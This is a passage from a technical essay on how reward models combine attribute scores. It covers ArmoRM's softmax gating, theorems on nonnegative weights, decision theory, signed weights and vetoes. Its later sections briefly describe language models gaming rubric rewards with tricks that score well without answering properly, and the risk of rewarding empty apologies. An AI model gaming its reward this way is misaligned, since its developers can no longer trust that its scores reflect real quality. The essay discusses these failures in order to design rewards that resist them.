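In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) proves that at least one of Ville's two statements is true, starting from a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873. Gordan showed that, for any matrix *M*, either *Mv* = 0 for some nonnegative, nonzero *v*, or every entry of *u*ᵀ*M* is positive for some *u*. Let *M* be the matrix [*D*ᵀ *I*], where *I* is the identity matrix, and split *v* into two parts, *p* and *q*. Then *Mv* = 0 means that *D*ᵀ*p* + *q* = 0. If *p* were zero, *q* would be zero too, but *v* is nonzero, so *p* must be nonzero.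 Since *D*ᵀ*p* = −*q* has no positive entry, *p* satisfies Ville's second statement. So if Ville's second statement is false, no such *v* exists, and by Gordan's theorem there is a *u* for which every entry of both *Du* and *u* is positive. This *u* is the required set of weights.

The proof gives strictly positive weights, as a softmax requires. *On a class of theorems equivalent to Farkas's lemma* (Perng, 2017) gives a quicker argument for the same point. If some nonnegative weights satisfy every comparison strictly, they will still do so after a small enough amount is added to each weight. Dividing by the total then makes the weights add up to one, and a softmax can output any positive weights that do. A softmax can therefore satisfy any strict preferences that nonnegative weights can, even though it cannot output a zero. That limit matters only if an attribute should make no difference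 at all.

Von Stengel also connects Ville's theorem with game theory. In the game, one player chooses weights that add up to one, and an opponent chooses the comparison on which those weights do worst. The first player's payoff is the preferred response's lead in that comparison. The game's value is the largest lead that any weights can guarantee on every comparison, and suitable weights exist exactly when it is positive. In the teasing example the value is zero, which the first player gets by putting all the weight on accuracy, where everything ties. If the teasing scores 0.7 on harm avoidance, the value rises to about 0.067, with weights of about 0.53 on enjoyment and 0.47 on harm avoidance. A standard linear program can compute the value, and also returns a *p* that identifies the conflicting comparisons if the value isn't positive.

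Each prompt has its own matrix *D*, so algebraically the gate could solve each one separately. A real gate has less freedom because it is one network with a limited number of parameters, and it will tend to give similar prompts similar weights. Ville's theorem therefore gives an upper limit on what gating can achieve, and that limit is high if the data contain only one comparison per prompt. If the 19 score differences in ArmoRM were independent coin tosses, the preferred response would score lower on all 19 only about once in 524,000 comparisons. The real scores are strongly correlated, so this should happen more often. Still, with so many attributes, there are often weights that agree with an annotator's choice, whether or not they reflect the annotator's reasons.

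### Amplifying, attenuating and the softmax

Nonnegative weights are best at amplifying and attenuating attributes. Between the friendly request and the cruel one, the weight on enjoyment fell from 0.6 to 0.2 and the weight on harm avoidance rose from 0.2 to 0.6. However, the gate can't make such changes independently, because the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1.

Multiplying all the weights for a prompt by the same positive number multiplies every reward difference by that number and leaves the ranking of responses alone. So within a prompt only the ratios of the weights affect the ranking. The softmax sets the ratio for any two attributes from the gate's raw outputs *z*:

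$$\frac{w_i(x)}{w_j(x)} = e^{\,z_i(x) - z_j(x)}$$

Suppose the weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), with enjoyment first and accuracy second, and something in the prompt should make enjoyment three times as important. Raising enjoyment's raw output by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) triples the ratio of its weight to each of the others. The new weights are about (0.43, 0.14, 0.43). Enjoyment's weight has only a little more than doubled, and accuracy's has dropped from 0.20 to 0.14, although nothing in the prompt had any bearing on accuracy. The ranking is still the same as with weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.6), where enjoyment's weight triples and the others do not change.

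Dancy would distinguish a case where one reason gets stronger from a case where all the others get weaker. If you are the only person who can help someone, their need is a stronger reason to help, but your promise to meet a friend at the café is no weaker than before. You can't tell from the ranking of your options in that one situation whether the need is stronger or every other reason is weaker. Comparing situations might show which, if the size of a reward difference meant the same thing in each. But if two responses differ only by 0.5 in accuracy, the more accurate one leads by 0.10 before the change to the weights and by 0.07 after it. A reader who took these numbers at face value would think that accuracy now mattered less.

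The softmax also cannot amplify every attribute at once. Suppose helpfulness, accuracy and the other attributes all matter ten times as much for a question about a drug dose as for a question about a pub quiz. Multiplying every weight by ten and then rescaling them to sum to one gives back the original weights. One response's lead over another is a weighted average of its leads on the separate attributes, so it can never be larger than the largest of them. The scale β doesn't help, because Wang and colleagues use a single value for all prompts.

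This could distort the ratios as well. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger reward difference means that annotators agree more. Suppose they are nearly unanimous on one kind of prompt and divided on another, although the differences in attribute scores are similar. The gate cannot enlarge all the differences on the first kind of prompt. It can fit the near-unanimity only by shifting weight towards attributes on which the chosen responses score much higher than the rejected ones, which also changes how the model trades the attributes off against one another.

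None of this matters to a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. It can matter when a language model learns from rewards on many prompts, because larger reward differences have more influence on training unless the developer rescales the rewards for each prompt. An easy fix is to multiply the softmax weights by a positive number that also depends on the prompt. The gate could then increase all the weights at once, though it still couldn't reverse the polarity of any attribute. But the size of the reward differences would still measure agreement among annotators rather than importance, since annotators may be unanimous about the spelling of a word and evenly split on a serious medical decision.

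### The same restriction in decision theory

Decision analysts studied these formulas long before reward models existed. Multi-attribute utility theory assigns a single number, a utility, to options that differ in several respects, such as cars with different prices, brakes and seat sizes. The dominance result corresponds to the theory's Pareto condition, under which an option that is at least as good on every attribute is at least as good overall. (The name comes from economics, where the "attributes" are the interests of different people.) The condition is hard to deny if every attribute makes an option better in every setting, but a holist doubts that being enjoyable, or being long, always does so.

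Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives helped make mutual preferential independence a standard condition in the field. It requires that trade-offs among any of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. When it holds, a sum over the attributes can represent a person's ranking, as *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) explains. The reward for any one prompt meets this condition. In the humiliation case, a gain of 0.3 in enjoyment offsets a loss of 0.1 in harm avoidance, however accurate the response is. For the friendly speech, a gain of about 0.03 is enough. The gate thus lets trade-offs depend on the prompt, but not on the response's other scores.

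Keeney's condition of utility independence, the subject of *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), comes closer to the question about polarity. An attribute *Y* is utility independent of everything else, *Z*, if a person's preferences among gambles on *Y* are the same at every fixed level of *Z*. Nahas (1977), in *Preference Modeling of Utility Surfaces*, gives Keeney's equivalent formula:

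$$u(y,z) = f_2(z) + f_1(z)\,u(y,z_0), \qquad f_1(z) > 0$$

Here *z*₀ is any reference level of *Z*. The function *f*₂ adds an amount that doesn't depend on *y*, and *f*₁ changes how much *y* matters. ArmoRM's reward has this form if *y* is the score on one attribute and *z* is the prompt and all the other scores. The factor *f*₁ is then the attribute's weight for the current prompt divided by its weight for the reference prompt. Amplifiers make *f*₁ larger and attenuators make it smaller. Requiring *f*₁ to be positive rules out polarity reversals, and in this theory that requirement is a substantive assumption about a person's preferences.

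Peter Fishburn and Keeney later relaxed this condition in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975). The generalised condition keeps the formula but drops the requirement that *f*₁ be positive. A change in *z* can then make a person indifferent to *y* or reverse their preferences about it. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* also allows for both possibilities in its generalised conditions. A reward model built on the generalised condition would match ArmoRM except that its weights could be negative.

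Fishburn and Keeney also found that reversals are hard to keep out. Under various generalised assumptions, they showed, utility takes one of three forms, called additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive. If utility has no upper or lower limit, then either preferences over some attributes reverse or the additive form must hold. The multiplicative form for two attributes shows why:

$$u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + k\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2$$

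One extra unit of *u*₁ adds *k*₁(1 + *k k*₂*u*₂) to the total. With *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 2, this is 0.5(1 + *u*₂), so the extra unit adds 1 when *u*₂ is 1 but subtracts 1 when *u*₂ is −3. If *u*₂ has no lower limit, the sign must change somewhere unless *k* = 0, which gives a plain sum. So once attributes interact, even this simple formula produces a reversal if the scale extends far enough. ArmoRM avoids this because it multiplies its scores by weights and never by one another.

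Decision analysts are supposed to check an independence condition against the decision maker's preferences before relying on a formula that assumes it. Nahas complained that most work in his field nevertheless imposed the same condition on every attribute for the sake of symmetry. He preferred to find out which conditions a person's preferences met and build the formula from those alone, and he demonstrated this on one decision maker's preferences among cars, using twelve attributes. By contrast, the reward model ArmoRM imposes nonnegative weights on all 19 of its attributes without any such check. It may well be true that safety should never count against a response, but that is no reason to think the same of verbosity.

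## Where a reversed sign can come from

A developer who thinks that humour or length should sometimes count against a response can still use weighted sums of fixed attributes. The minus sign can come from the gate, the list of attributes, a correction to the scores, or weights set separately for each kind of prompt. All of these can be made to work, but most lose some of what made nonnegative weights attractive.

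### A gate that can output negative weights

The simplest change is to remove the softmax and use the gate's raw outputs as the weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,s_i(x,y), \qquad a_i(x) \text{ any real number}$$

Suppose the gate outputs weights of −0.3 for enjoyment, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for harm avoidance when the user requests jokes that will humiliate a colleague. With the same attribute scores as before, the polite reply gets a reward of 0.58, the flat jokes 0.10 and the sharp jokes −0.11. Being funny now counts against a response, so the reward model no longer gives the highest reward to the funniest of several equally cruel sets of jokes. The gate can still give enjoyment a weight of 0.6 for the friendly speech, so the polarity of enjoyment reverses between the two requests.

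The sharp jokes dominate the flat ones but now lose to them, so the guarantee that came with nonnegative weights no longer holds. The developer loses that guarantee for every attribute, including honesty, even if they only wanted humour and length to change direction.

A compromise is to free only some of the weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i \in P} w_i(x)\,s_i(x,y) + \sum_{j \in Q} a_j(x)\,s_j(x,y), \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0$$

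*P* might contain honesty and safety, and *Q* might contain humour and verbosity. If two responses have the same scores on everything in *Q*, the one that scores at least as high on everything in *P* never gets the lower reward. This guarantee is weaker than the original, but it is probably the part worth keeping. The developer also has to decide in advance which attributes may reverse sign.

Signed weights are also harder to interpret. In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, which would reveal a bias towards long answers. Such percentages make sense only if all the contributions have the same sign. If helpfulness contributes 0.5 and length contributes −0.3, the total is 0.2, and helpfulness accounts for 250% of it.

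An attribute can have a negative weight without counting against a response. ArmoRM has two helpfulness attributes. If their scores always agreed, weights of 3 and −2 would give the same rewards as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The gate would appear to penalise one kind of helpfulness, although a more helpful response would raise both scores and get a higher reward. In practice the scores differ a little, and large opposing weights magnify the difference. If the two scores have independent errors of the same size, weights of 3 and −2 produce an error about five times as large as equal weights.

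Attributes this similar are common. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. About 1,000 annotators rated responses on five attributes, and the correlation between the helpfulness and correctness ratings was 0.94. A developer can discourage huge opposing weights by penalising large weights during training, but a softmax rules them out.

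### Attributes that come with their opposites

The developer could instead keep the softmax and add each attribute's opposite to the list. If scores run from 0 to 1, the opposite of a score *s* is 1 − *s*. Let the gate give a weight of *p* to the attribute and *q* to its opposite. Together they contribute

$$p\,s + q\,(1-s) = (p-q)\,s + q$$

The final *q* is the same for every response to the prompt, so it does not affect how responses compare. The net weight on the attribute is *p* − *q*, which can be negative even when neither *p* nor *q* is.

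Suppose the gate assigns the cruel request weights of 0.1 for enjoyment, 0.4 for its opposite, 0.1 for accuracy and 0.4 for harm avoidance. The polite reply then scores 0.75, the flat jokes 0.43 and the sharp jokes 0.22. Enjoyment has a net weight of −0.3, and the flat jokes score 0.21 higher than the sharp ones, the same margin as with the signed gate.

This equivalence holds for any signed weights. Dividing them all by a large enough number makes their absolute values add up to less than one without changing the ranking of responses. Each positive weight then goes to its attribute, and the size of each negative weight goes to the attribute's opposite. Whatever is left is shared equally among all the attributes and opposites. These equal shares cancel within each pair, and the resulting weights are positive and add up to one. A softmax gate with a doubled list can therefore rank responses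 in any way that a signed gate can, so nonnegative weights prevent reversals only when the list lacks opposites.

The dominance result still holds for the doubled list, but it no longer rules anything out. A response that scores higher on an attribute must score lower on its opposite, so no response can dominate another. Individual weights also become harder to interpret. Weights of 0.40 and 0.38 on a pair look important but contribute almost nothing, since only their difference affects the total. As with the signed gate, a developer can limit these problems by adding opposites for verbosity and humour but not for honesty.

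Lists can also contain unplanned partial opposites. HelpSteer2's guidelines define a coherent response partly as one without redundant or repeated information. Its verbosity rating rises with length, whether the extra words are repetition or what the guidelines call "rich and insightful detail". Repetition should therefore raise a response's verbosity score and lower its coherence score. A gate could make repetition count against a response, without any negative weights, by moving weight from verbosity to coherence. This shift could not make useful detail count against a response, because useful detail needn't lower coherence.

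### Rewarding closeness to a target

People often want neither the longest possible answer nor the shortest. Suppose that a prompt calls for a verbosity of *t*, and that the reward falls with the squared distance from it:

$$-(s-t)^2 = 2t\cdot s + 1\cdot(-s^2) - t^2$$

The last term is constant for a given prompt. The rest is a weighted sum of two fixed attributes, *s* and −*s*², whose weights, 2*t* and 1, are nonnegative whenever *t* is. This is a variation on pairing an attribute with its opposite, since one rises with verbosity and the other falls.

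HelpSteer2's ratings run from 0 to 4. Increasing verbosity from 1 to 2 lowers the expression by 3 for a yes-or-no question with a target of 0, but raises it by 3 for a detailed explanation with a target of 3. So the polarity of extra verbosity depends on the prompt. It also depends on the response, because going from 3 to 4 would overshoot the explanation's target. A signed weight on *s* alone can't capture the dependence on the response, since it has the same sign for every response to a prompt.

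SteerLM, NVIDIA's method for training language models, uses targets of roughly this kind. The model receives the desired attribute levels along with the prompt and learns to produce a response that matches them. With an earlier version of the HelpSteer2 dataset, the default target was 4 on all five attributes. HelpSteer2's responses are about three times as long as that version's, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA got better results by asking for a 2 on verbosity and complexity and a 4 on the rest. Their SteerLM 2.0 converts each predicted score into a probability distribution over the possible ratings and favours responses that are likely to have the requested ratings, so a response can be too verbose as well as too terse. But they used the same targets for every prompt, so the ideal verbosity never changed.

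*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's attributes, including verbosity, to define many target preferences and tests how well models can steer towards each. It proposes having a language model score responses on one attribute at a time, using a definition of the attribute and a few examples. Extra detail can bring a response closer to one person's target and further from another's. This is the personalised counterpart of a polarity reversal, but the target is given, so the model doesn't have to work out from the prompt whether more detail would be welcome.

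Targets require more accurate attribute heads than weights do. If a head overestimates every response's verbosity by one point, the error cancels when a linear reward compares two responses. But with a target of 2, the same error makes a response with a true verbosity of 1 score as ideal. Verbosity is also hard to rate consistently. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, HelpSteer2's annotators reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity, even after extensive filtering.

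### The sign in ArmoRM's verbosity correction

ArmoRM already contains a minus sign that its gate did not produce. To reduce the bias towards long answers, it subtracts a fixed multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score *v* from each attribute score before the gate's weights apply. Collecting the terms in *v* shows what this does to the reward:

$$r = \sum_i w_i(x)\,(s_i - \lambda_i v) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,s_i - v\sum_i w_i(x)\,\lambda_i$$

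Verbosity is itself one of the 19 attributes, so *v* appears in both sums. Any multiple of *v* left over in its own corrected score would still be perfectly correlated with *v*, so the correction has to remove all of it (λ = 1). Verbosity's own terms then cancel, and its net coefficient is

$$c_v(x) = -\sum_{i \ne v} w_i(x)\,\lambda_i$$

The weights change with the prompt, but the λᵢ don't. If every λᵢ is positive, extra verbosity counts against a response on every prompt, although by different amounts. The coefficient can change sign between prompts only if some λᵢ are positive and others negative. An attribute would normally have a negative λᵢ if its scores tend to fall as verbosity rises, in which case the correction adds some of the verbosity score back to the attribute's score.

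Suppose there are two attributes besides verbosity, with λ values of 0.5 and −0.2. (These numbers are invented, and verbosity's own weight is negligible.)

| Prompt | Weight on attribute 1 (λ = 0.5) | Weight on attribute 2 (λ = −0.2) | Net coefficient on verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.36 |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.13 |

Verbosity counts against a response to the first prompt and in favour of a response to the second, even though the weights are nonnegative for both prompts. The dominance result still holds because it applies to the corrected scores.

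This is an awkward way to get a reversal, because the gate can't set the sign of verbosity's coefficient independently of its other weights. Suppose attribute 1 is accuracy and attribute 2 is readability. A user who wants an exhaustive and scrupulously accurate report needs a high weight on accuracy, but any weight on accuracy above about 0.29 makes verbosity count against the report. More attributes give the gate more flexibility, but verbosity's net coefficient always stays between minus the largest λᵢ and minus the most negative λᵢ. The correction also can't reverse the sign of humour or any other attribute that might need to reverse.

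On the released model's download page, Wang and colleagues print the coefficients for one prompt, a request for synonyms of "beautiful". Verbosity's coefficient is −0.109, the second-largest in absolute size, so a response that scores 0.3 higher on verbosity loses about 0.03 of reward if its other raw scores stay the same. A negative coefficient also means that at least one λᵢ is positive.

One prompt can't show whether the sign ever changes. The page doesn't list the λᵢ, but they come with the model as part of a matrix, so anyone who downloads the model can check whether their signs are mixed. Most of the attributes correlate with verbosity, so most of the λᵢ are probably positive. If a few are negative, the gate would still have to put a lot of weight on those attributes before verbosity counted in a response's favour. A reversal is therefore possible but probably rare, and easy to test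 for.

Nadaf used a different method to measure how reward models treat verbosity. He compared hidden states for contrasting responses to find a direction that represents verbosity, then pushed other hidden states along it. This lowered ArmoRM's reward very slightly and raised Skywork's. But because he averages ArmoRM's 19 heads, his method can't detect a change of sign between prompts. The sign also seems to depend on the method, since Skywork penalised the longer responses in a separate test on three pairs.

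### A fixed penalty

A reward model can have a negative weight without any reversal. The reward models that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 output five attribute scores, and the developer adds them up with weights that are the same for every prompt. NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, the download page for the version with 70 billion parameters, recommends these weights to anyone who wants a single number:

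| Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

The 340-billion-parameter version has a weight of −0.33 on verbosity. In both models, verbosity counts against a response whatever the prompt. This is atomism about verbosity even on Dancy's definition, because the polarity is fixed, though negative.

HelpSteer2's guidelines include a case where the penalty works well. A user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is simply "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence. The guidelines rate them as follows:

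| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With the recommended weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. Verbosity accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9 difference, because the sentence's higher complexity nearly makes up for its lower helpfulness. The same penalty would apply if the user had asked for a thorough explanation. But the annotators judged verbosity relative to what the prompt asked for, so the score already reflects some of the context, which reduces the harm.

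The negative weight is weak evidence that people dislike verbosity. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, the benchmark on which they then reported their results. In their own data, verbosity correlates slightly positively with helpfulness (0.06). The signs can differ because the correlation ignores the other attributes, while the weight describes what happens when their scores stay the same. But when they used the 70-billion-parameter model to train language models by two standard methods, they left verbosity and complexity out of the sum and kept the other three weights.

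### Different weights for different kinds of request

A fixed penalty becomes a reversal if the weights depend on the kind of prompt. Let *c*(*x*) be the class to which a prompt belongs, and give each class its own signed weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i a_{i,\,c(x)}\,s_i(x,y)$$

Refusing is the clearest case, because a developer wants a model to refuse when someone asks how to build a bomb but not when someone asks how to kill a frozen process. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Tong Mu and colleagues described in 2024, a language model judges whether simple propositions about a response are true, such as that it refuses, apologises or is judgmental. Which of these are desirable depends on whether OpenAI's policy calls for a firm refusal, a gentler one (for instance, when a user mentions self-harm) or a full answer.

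Invented weights show how this can work:

| Proposition | Weight if the model should refuse | Weight if it should comply |
|---|---|---|
| The response refuses | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| The response apologises | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| The response is judgmental | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each proposition scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A short, apologetic refusal gets 1.3 for the bomb request and −1.2 for the computer question. A full answer gets 0 for both because none of the propositions is true of it. Refusing and apologising count for a response in one class and against it in the other, while being judgmental counts against it in both.

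Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to synthetic responses that they had ranked according to the policy. They added the weighted sum of the propositions to the score from an ordinary reward model, and penalised the weights whenever a better response *A* failed to beat a worse response *B* by a clear margin:

$$\text{loss} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - [R(x,A) - R(x,B)]\bigr)$$

Here *R* is the combined reward, and the loss is zero once *A* leads by at least 1. Fitting is quick because there are so few weights to adjust. The intended polarity comes from a written policy, whereas with a signed gate it would have to be inferred from annotators' choices. The fitted weights still need careful interpretation, because they only correct the ordinary reward model's errors. If that model already favoured refusals too strongly on dangerous requests, the fitted weight on refusing could be small or even negative,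 even though the policy calls for a refusal.

The drawback of classes is that somebody has to define them and something has to assign each prompt to the right one. If a classifier mistakes the question about a frozen process for a dangerous request, the polite refusal goes from trailing the full answer by 1.2 to leading it by 1.3. Averaging the weights according to the classifier's confidence makes such mistakes less costly:

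$$a_i(x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,a_{i,c}$$

If the classifier assigns a prompt equal probability of belonging to either class, refusing gets a weight of zero. At 90% confidence that the model should refuse, the weight is 0.8. This is another signed gate, but it can only blend a few sets of weights that people have chosen or checked. It can't make being judgmental count in a response's favour on any prompt, because no class gives that proposition a positive weight.

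## Enabling and disabling conditions in the prompt and in the response

Nonnegative weights cannot reverse a reason, but they can switch one off and on, since a weight can fall almost to zero and rise again, as long as the gate has access to the condition that enables or disables the reason. ArmoRM's gate reads only the prompt, so its ability to do this depends on whether the condition is in the prompt, in the response or in neither.

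### Conditions in the prompt

Suppose a user asks for a script to rename some files and says they will run it once and then delete it. Readable code is normally better, but the user's plan plausibly disables readability as a reason, much as a threat disables a promise made under it as a reason to act. A gate can imitate the disabler by giving readability a weight near zero. It can imitate an enabler by raising that weight when users ask for code and keeping it near zero when they ask for sonnets.

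A softmax can easily bring a weight close to zero. If 19 attributes have equal weights of about 0.053, lowering one attribute's raw output by 4 reduces its weight to about 0.001. But the weight never reaches exactly zero, so readability can still break a tie, which a disabled reason shouldn't do. Exact ties are rare, though, and the effect is otherwise small if the weight is very close to zero. With the scale β at 100, where Wang and colleagues started it, and a readability gap of 0.5, the more readable script has a 51% chance of winning if readability's weight is 0.001 and a 62% chance if it is 0.01.

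A gate that needs exact zeros can use sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed for classification and for attention in neural networks. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every raw output and replaces negative results with zero:

$$w_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau)$$

The threshold is the number that makes the weights add up to one. For raw outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A softmax would give about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The drawback is that a small change in the raw output of a switched-off attribute usually has no effect on the weights. If the gate wrongly switches off readability for some prompt, a comparison on that prompt provides no training signal to switch it back on, and only training on other prompts can correct the mistake.

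Sparsemax weights still add up to one, so they can't all be zero. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another on every attribute, its total reward is 0.1 higher whatever the weights are. This difference is a mistake when none of the attributes is a reason to prefer either response. For example, a web designer might ask for a paragraph of nonsense to test a page layout. If the only attributes are coherence, complexity and humour, at least one must get a weight of a third or more, although none of them matters.

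The easy fix is to add a dummy attribute on which every response scores zero. The gate can then put 99% of the weight on the dummy, or all of it if the gate uses sparsemax. With the dummy, prompt-dependent weights can represent any enabler or disabler that the gate can detect in the prompt.

### Conditions in the response

Now suppose a user points out a mistake in the language model's previous answer. An apology makes the next response better if the response also corrects the mistake. Without the correction, the apology is empty and counts for nothing. Let *a* be 1 if the response apologises and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if it corrects the mistake and 0 otherwise. If the other scores stay the same, the part of the reward that can vary is

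$$w_a(x)\,a + w_b(x)\,b$$

The apology should improve a response that contains the correction, so (1, 1) must rank above (0, 1). Their rewards differ by *w*ₐ(*x*), which must therefore be positive. But the apology should make no difference without the correction, so (1, 0) must tie with (0, 0). Those rewards also differ by *w*ₐ(*x*), which must therefore be zero. All four responses answer the same prompt and share the same weights, so no gate that depends only on the prompt can satisfy both requirements.

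The proof does not assume nonnegative weights, so allowing negative weights doesn't help. Transforming the scores before adding them wouldn't help either, because if the reward is one function of *a* plus another function of *b*, the apology contributes the same amount with or without the correction.

The developer can either ignore all apologies or reward all of them, including empty ones. Rewarding them all is risky if the developer uses the reward model to help train a language model, because an apology is much easier to write than a correction.

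If the gate took the response as input along with the prompt, it could give the apology a positive weight only when the response contains the correction. But two responses to the same prompt could then have different weights, and nonnegative weights would no longer guarantee that a dominant response wins. Suppose *A* scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two attributes, and *B* scores 0.8 and 0.4. If the gate puts all of *A*'s weight on the second attribute and all of *B*'s on the first, *B* wins by 0.8 to 0.5.

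### Multiplying attributes

A more controlled solution is to leave the gate alone and add the product *ab* to the list of attributes. The product is 1 only if the response both apologises and corrects the mistake. The relevant part of the reward becomes

$$w_a\,a + w_b\,b + w_{ab}\,ab$$

The apology now contributes *w*ₐ + *w*ₐᵦ*b*, where *w*ₐᵦ is the weight on the product. If *w*ₐ is zero and *w*ₐᵦ is positive, the correction enables the apology. If both are positive, the apology contributes even without the correction, and the correction amplifies that contribution.

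This resembles an analysis by the philosopher Mark Vorobej (2012), who argues in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* that Dancy's enablers, intensifiers and attenuators do not need separate categories. He argues that all of them can be understood as considerations that are irrelevant on their own but change how strongly another consideration supports a conclusion, though he allows that some apparent enablers may be further reasons. The formula likewise represents enabling and amplifying with the same term.

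However, the product is symmetric, so it doesn't show which feature is the reason and which is the enabler. If neither *a* nor *b* had any weight of its own, one could equally say that the correction enables the apology or that the apology enables the correction. Dancy cares about this distinction, but it doesn't affect how responses are ranked.

Products of nonnegative scores with nonnegative weights cannot produce a reversal. The apology's contribution is smallest when *b* is zero, where it equals *w*ₐ, which can't be negative. But an empty apology might well be worse than none, since it can look like an attempt to placate the user. Representing this requires an attribute that falls when a response apologises without correcting anything, such as 1 − *a*(1 − *b*). This applies the method of pairing an attribute with its opposite to a combination of two attributes.

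The table compares three sums. The first is a plain sum with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The second has weights of 0.6 on the correction and 0.4 on the product. The third has weights of 0.5 on the correction, 0.3 on the product and 0.2 on avoiding empty apologies.

| Response | Plain sum | With product | With product and opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Apology only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
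| Correction only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Products of attributes can handle many of Dancy's cases in which one feature of an act affects another. If offensiveness disables humour as a reason for making a remark, the developer can multiply humour by inoffensiveness. But 19 attributes have 171 pairs and 969 triples, so somebody has to decide which products to include, or training has to select them.

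The scores must also stay at or above zero, but ArmoRM's verbosity correction can make them negative. For example, it might lower a very verbose response's correctness score from 0.2 to −0.25. Multiplying an apology score by that negative number would accidentally make the apology count against the response. Calculating the products from uncorrected scores, limited to between 0 and 1, would be safer.

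### Thresholds and vetoes

Some developers have made one score disable another without writing down a product. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language models of that name, describes a reward that switches between a safety score *S* and a helpfulness score *H*:

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } S < 0.15 \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response's helpfulness doesn't count if the prompt is tagged as risky or if the response itself looks unsafe. A prompt-only gate could reproduce the effect of the tag by putting all the weight on safety, but it couldn't reproduce the effect of the threshold, which depends on the response.

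On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. Helpfulness would therefore still count in favour of many unsafe responses to untagged prompts. On these prompts, the safety score doesn't affect the reward once it is above the threshold, so responses with safety scores of 0.2 and 0.95 get the same reward if they are equally helpful.

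The switch can also give a safer response a lower reward, which presumably nobody intended. If a response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, its reward is 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the reward switches to helpfulness and falls to 0.05. This happens only near the threshold and only if the response is very unhelpful.

A veto avoids this problem. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, train language models with lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They add special criteria to block tricks that the model has used to score well without answering properly. The reward is the share of all the criteria that the response meets, multiplied by a 1 or a 0 for each special criterion:

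$$R = (\text{share of criteria met}) \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_m$$

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the model wrote a Python script. The original criteria only required "a script", so their system added a special criterion that the script be for a sports broadcast. If the Python script failed only this criterion out of ten, a plain average would give it a reward of 0.9. The veto would reduce the reward to zero, because being the wrong kind of script disables everything else that would have counted in its favour.

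Li and colleagues compared the veto with weighted averaging in a simplified version of their system, using a language model with seven billion parameters. The veto did better on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weighted averaging | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| InfoBench | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| FollowBench (satisfaction level) | 2.80 | 2.91 |

This is useful evidence because it compares ways to enforce the special criteria. But the differences are modest and come from one small model, and the experiment tested the veto as a defence against tricks, which is narrower than representing every kind of disabler.

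With vetoes, one wrong criterion can cancel the reward for a good response. Li and colleagues' system checks for tricks by comparing the model's response with a reference answer from a stronger model. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions when it had the reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns language models that answer questions about images, goes further by treating the violation of a "pitfall" criterion as a disabler even for correctness. A confirmed violation cancels the credit for a correct final answer as well as the credit for the other criteria.

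Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combine vetoes with several other departures from a weighted sum. A response scores zero if it opens by praising the user's question or praises itself, whatever its other merits. They also allow one criterion to strengthen or weaken the effect of another. Their model improved by an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, but that figure is for the whole method and does not isolate the effect of the vetoes or interactions.

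Huang and colleagues call the weakening kind of interaction "antagonistic", which on Dancy's view could mean that one feature attenuates, disables or reverses another as a reason. Suppose humour has a weight of 0.4 on its own, and the product of humour and the response's solemnity has a negative weight. In a fully solemn response, a product weight of −0.3 would attenuate humour's contribution to 0.1, and −0.4 would disable it. At −0.6, humour would count against the response by 0.2.

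A veto cannot make humor count against a response. If it gives several equally cruel sets of jokes a reward of zero, they tie, even if being funny makes the cruelty worse and the least funny set should rank highest.

### The Choquet integral

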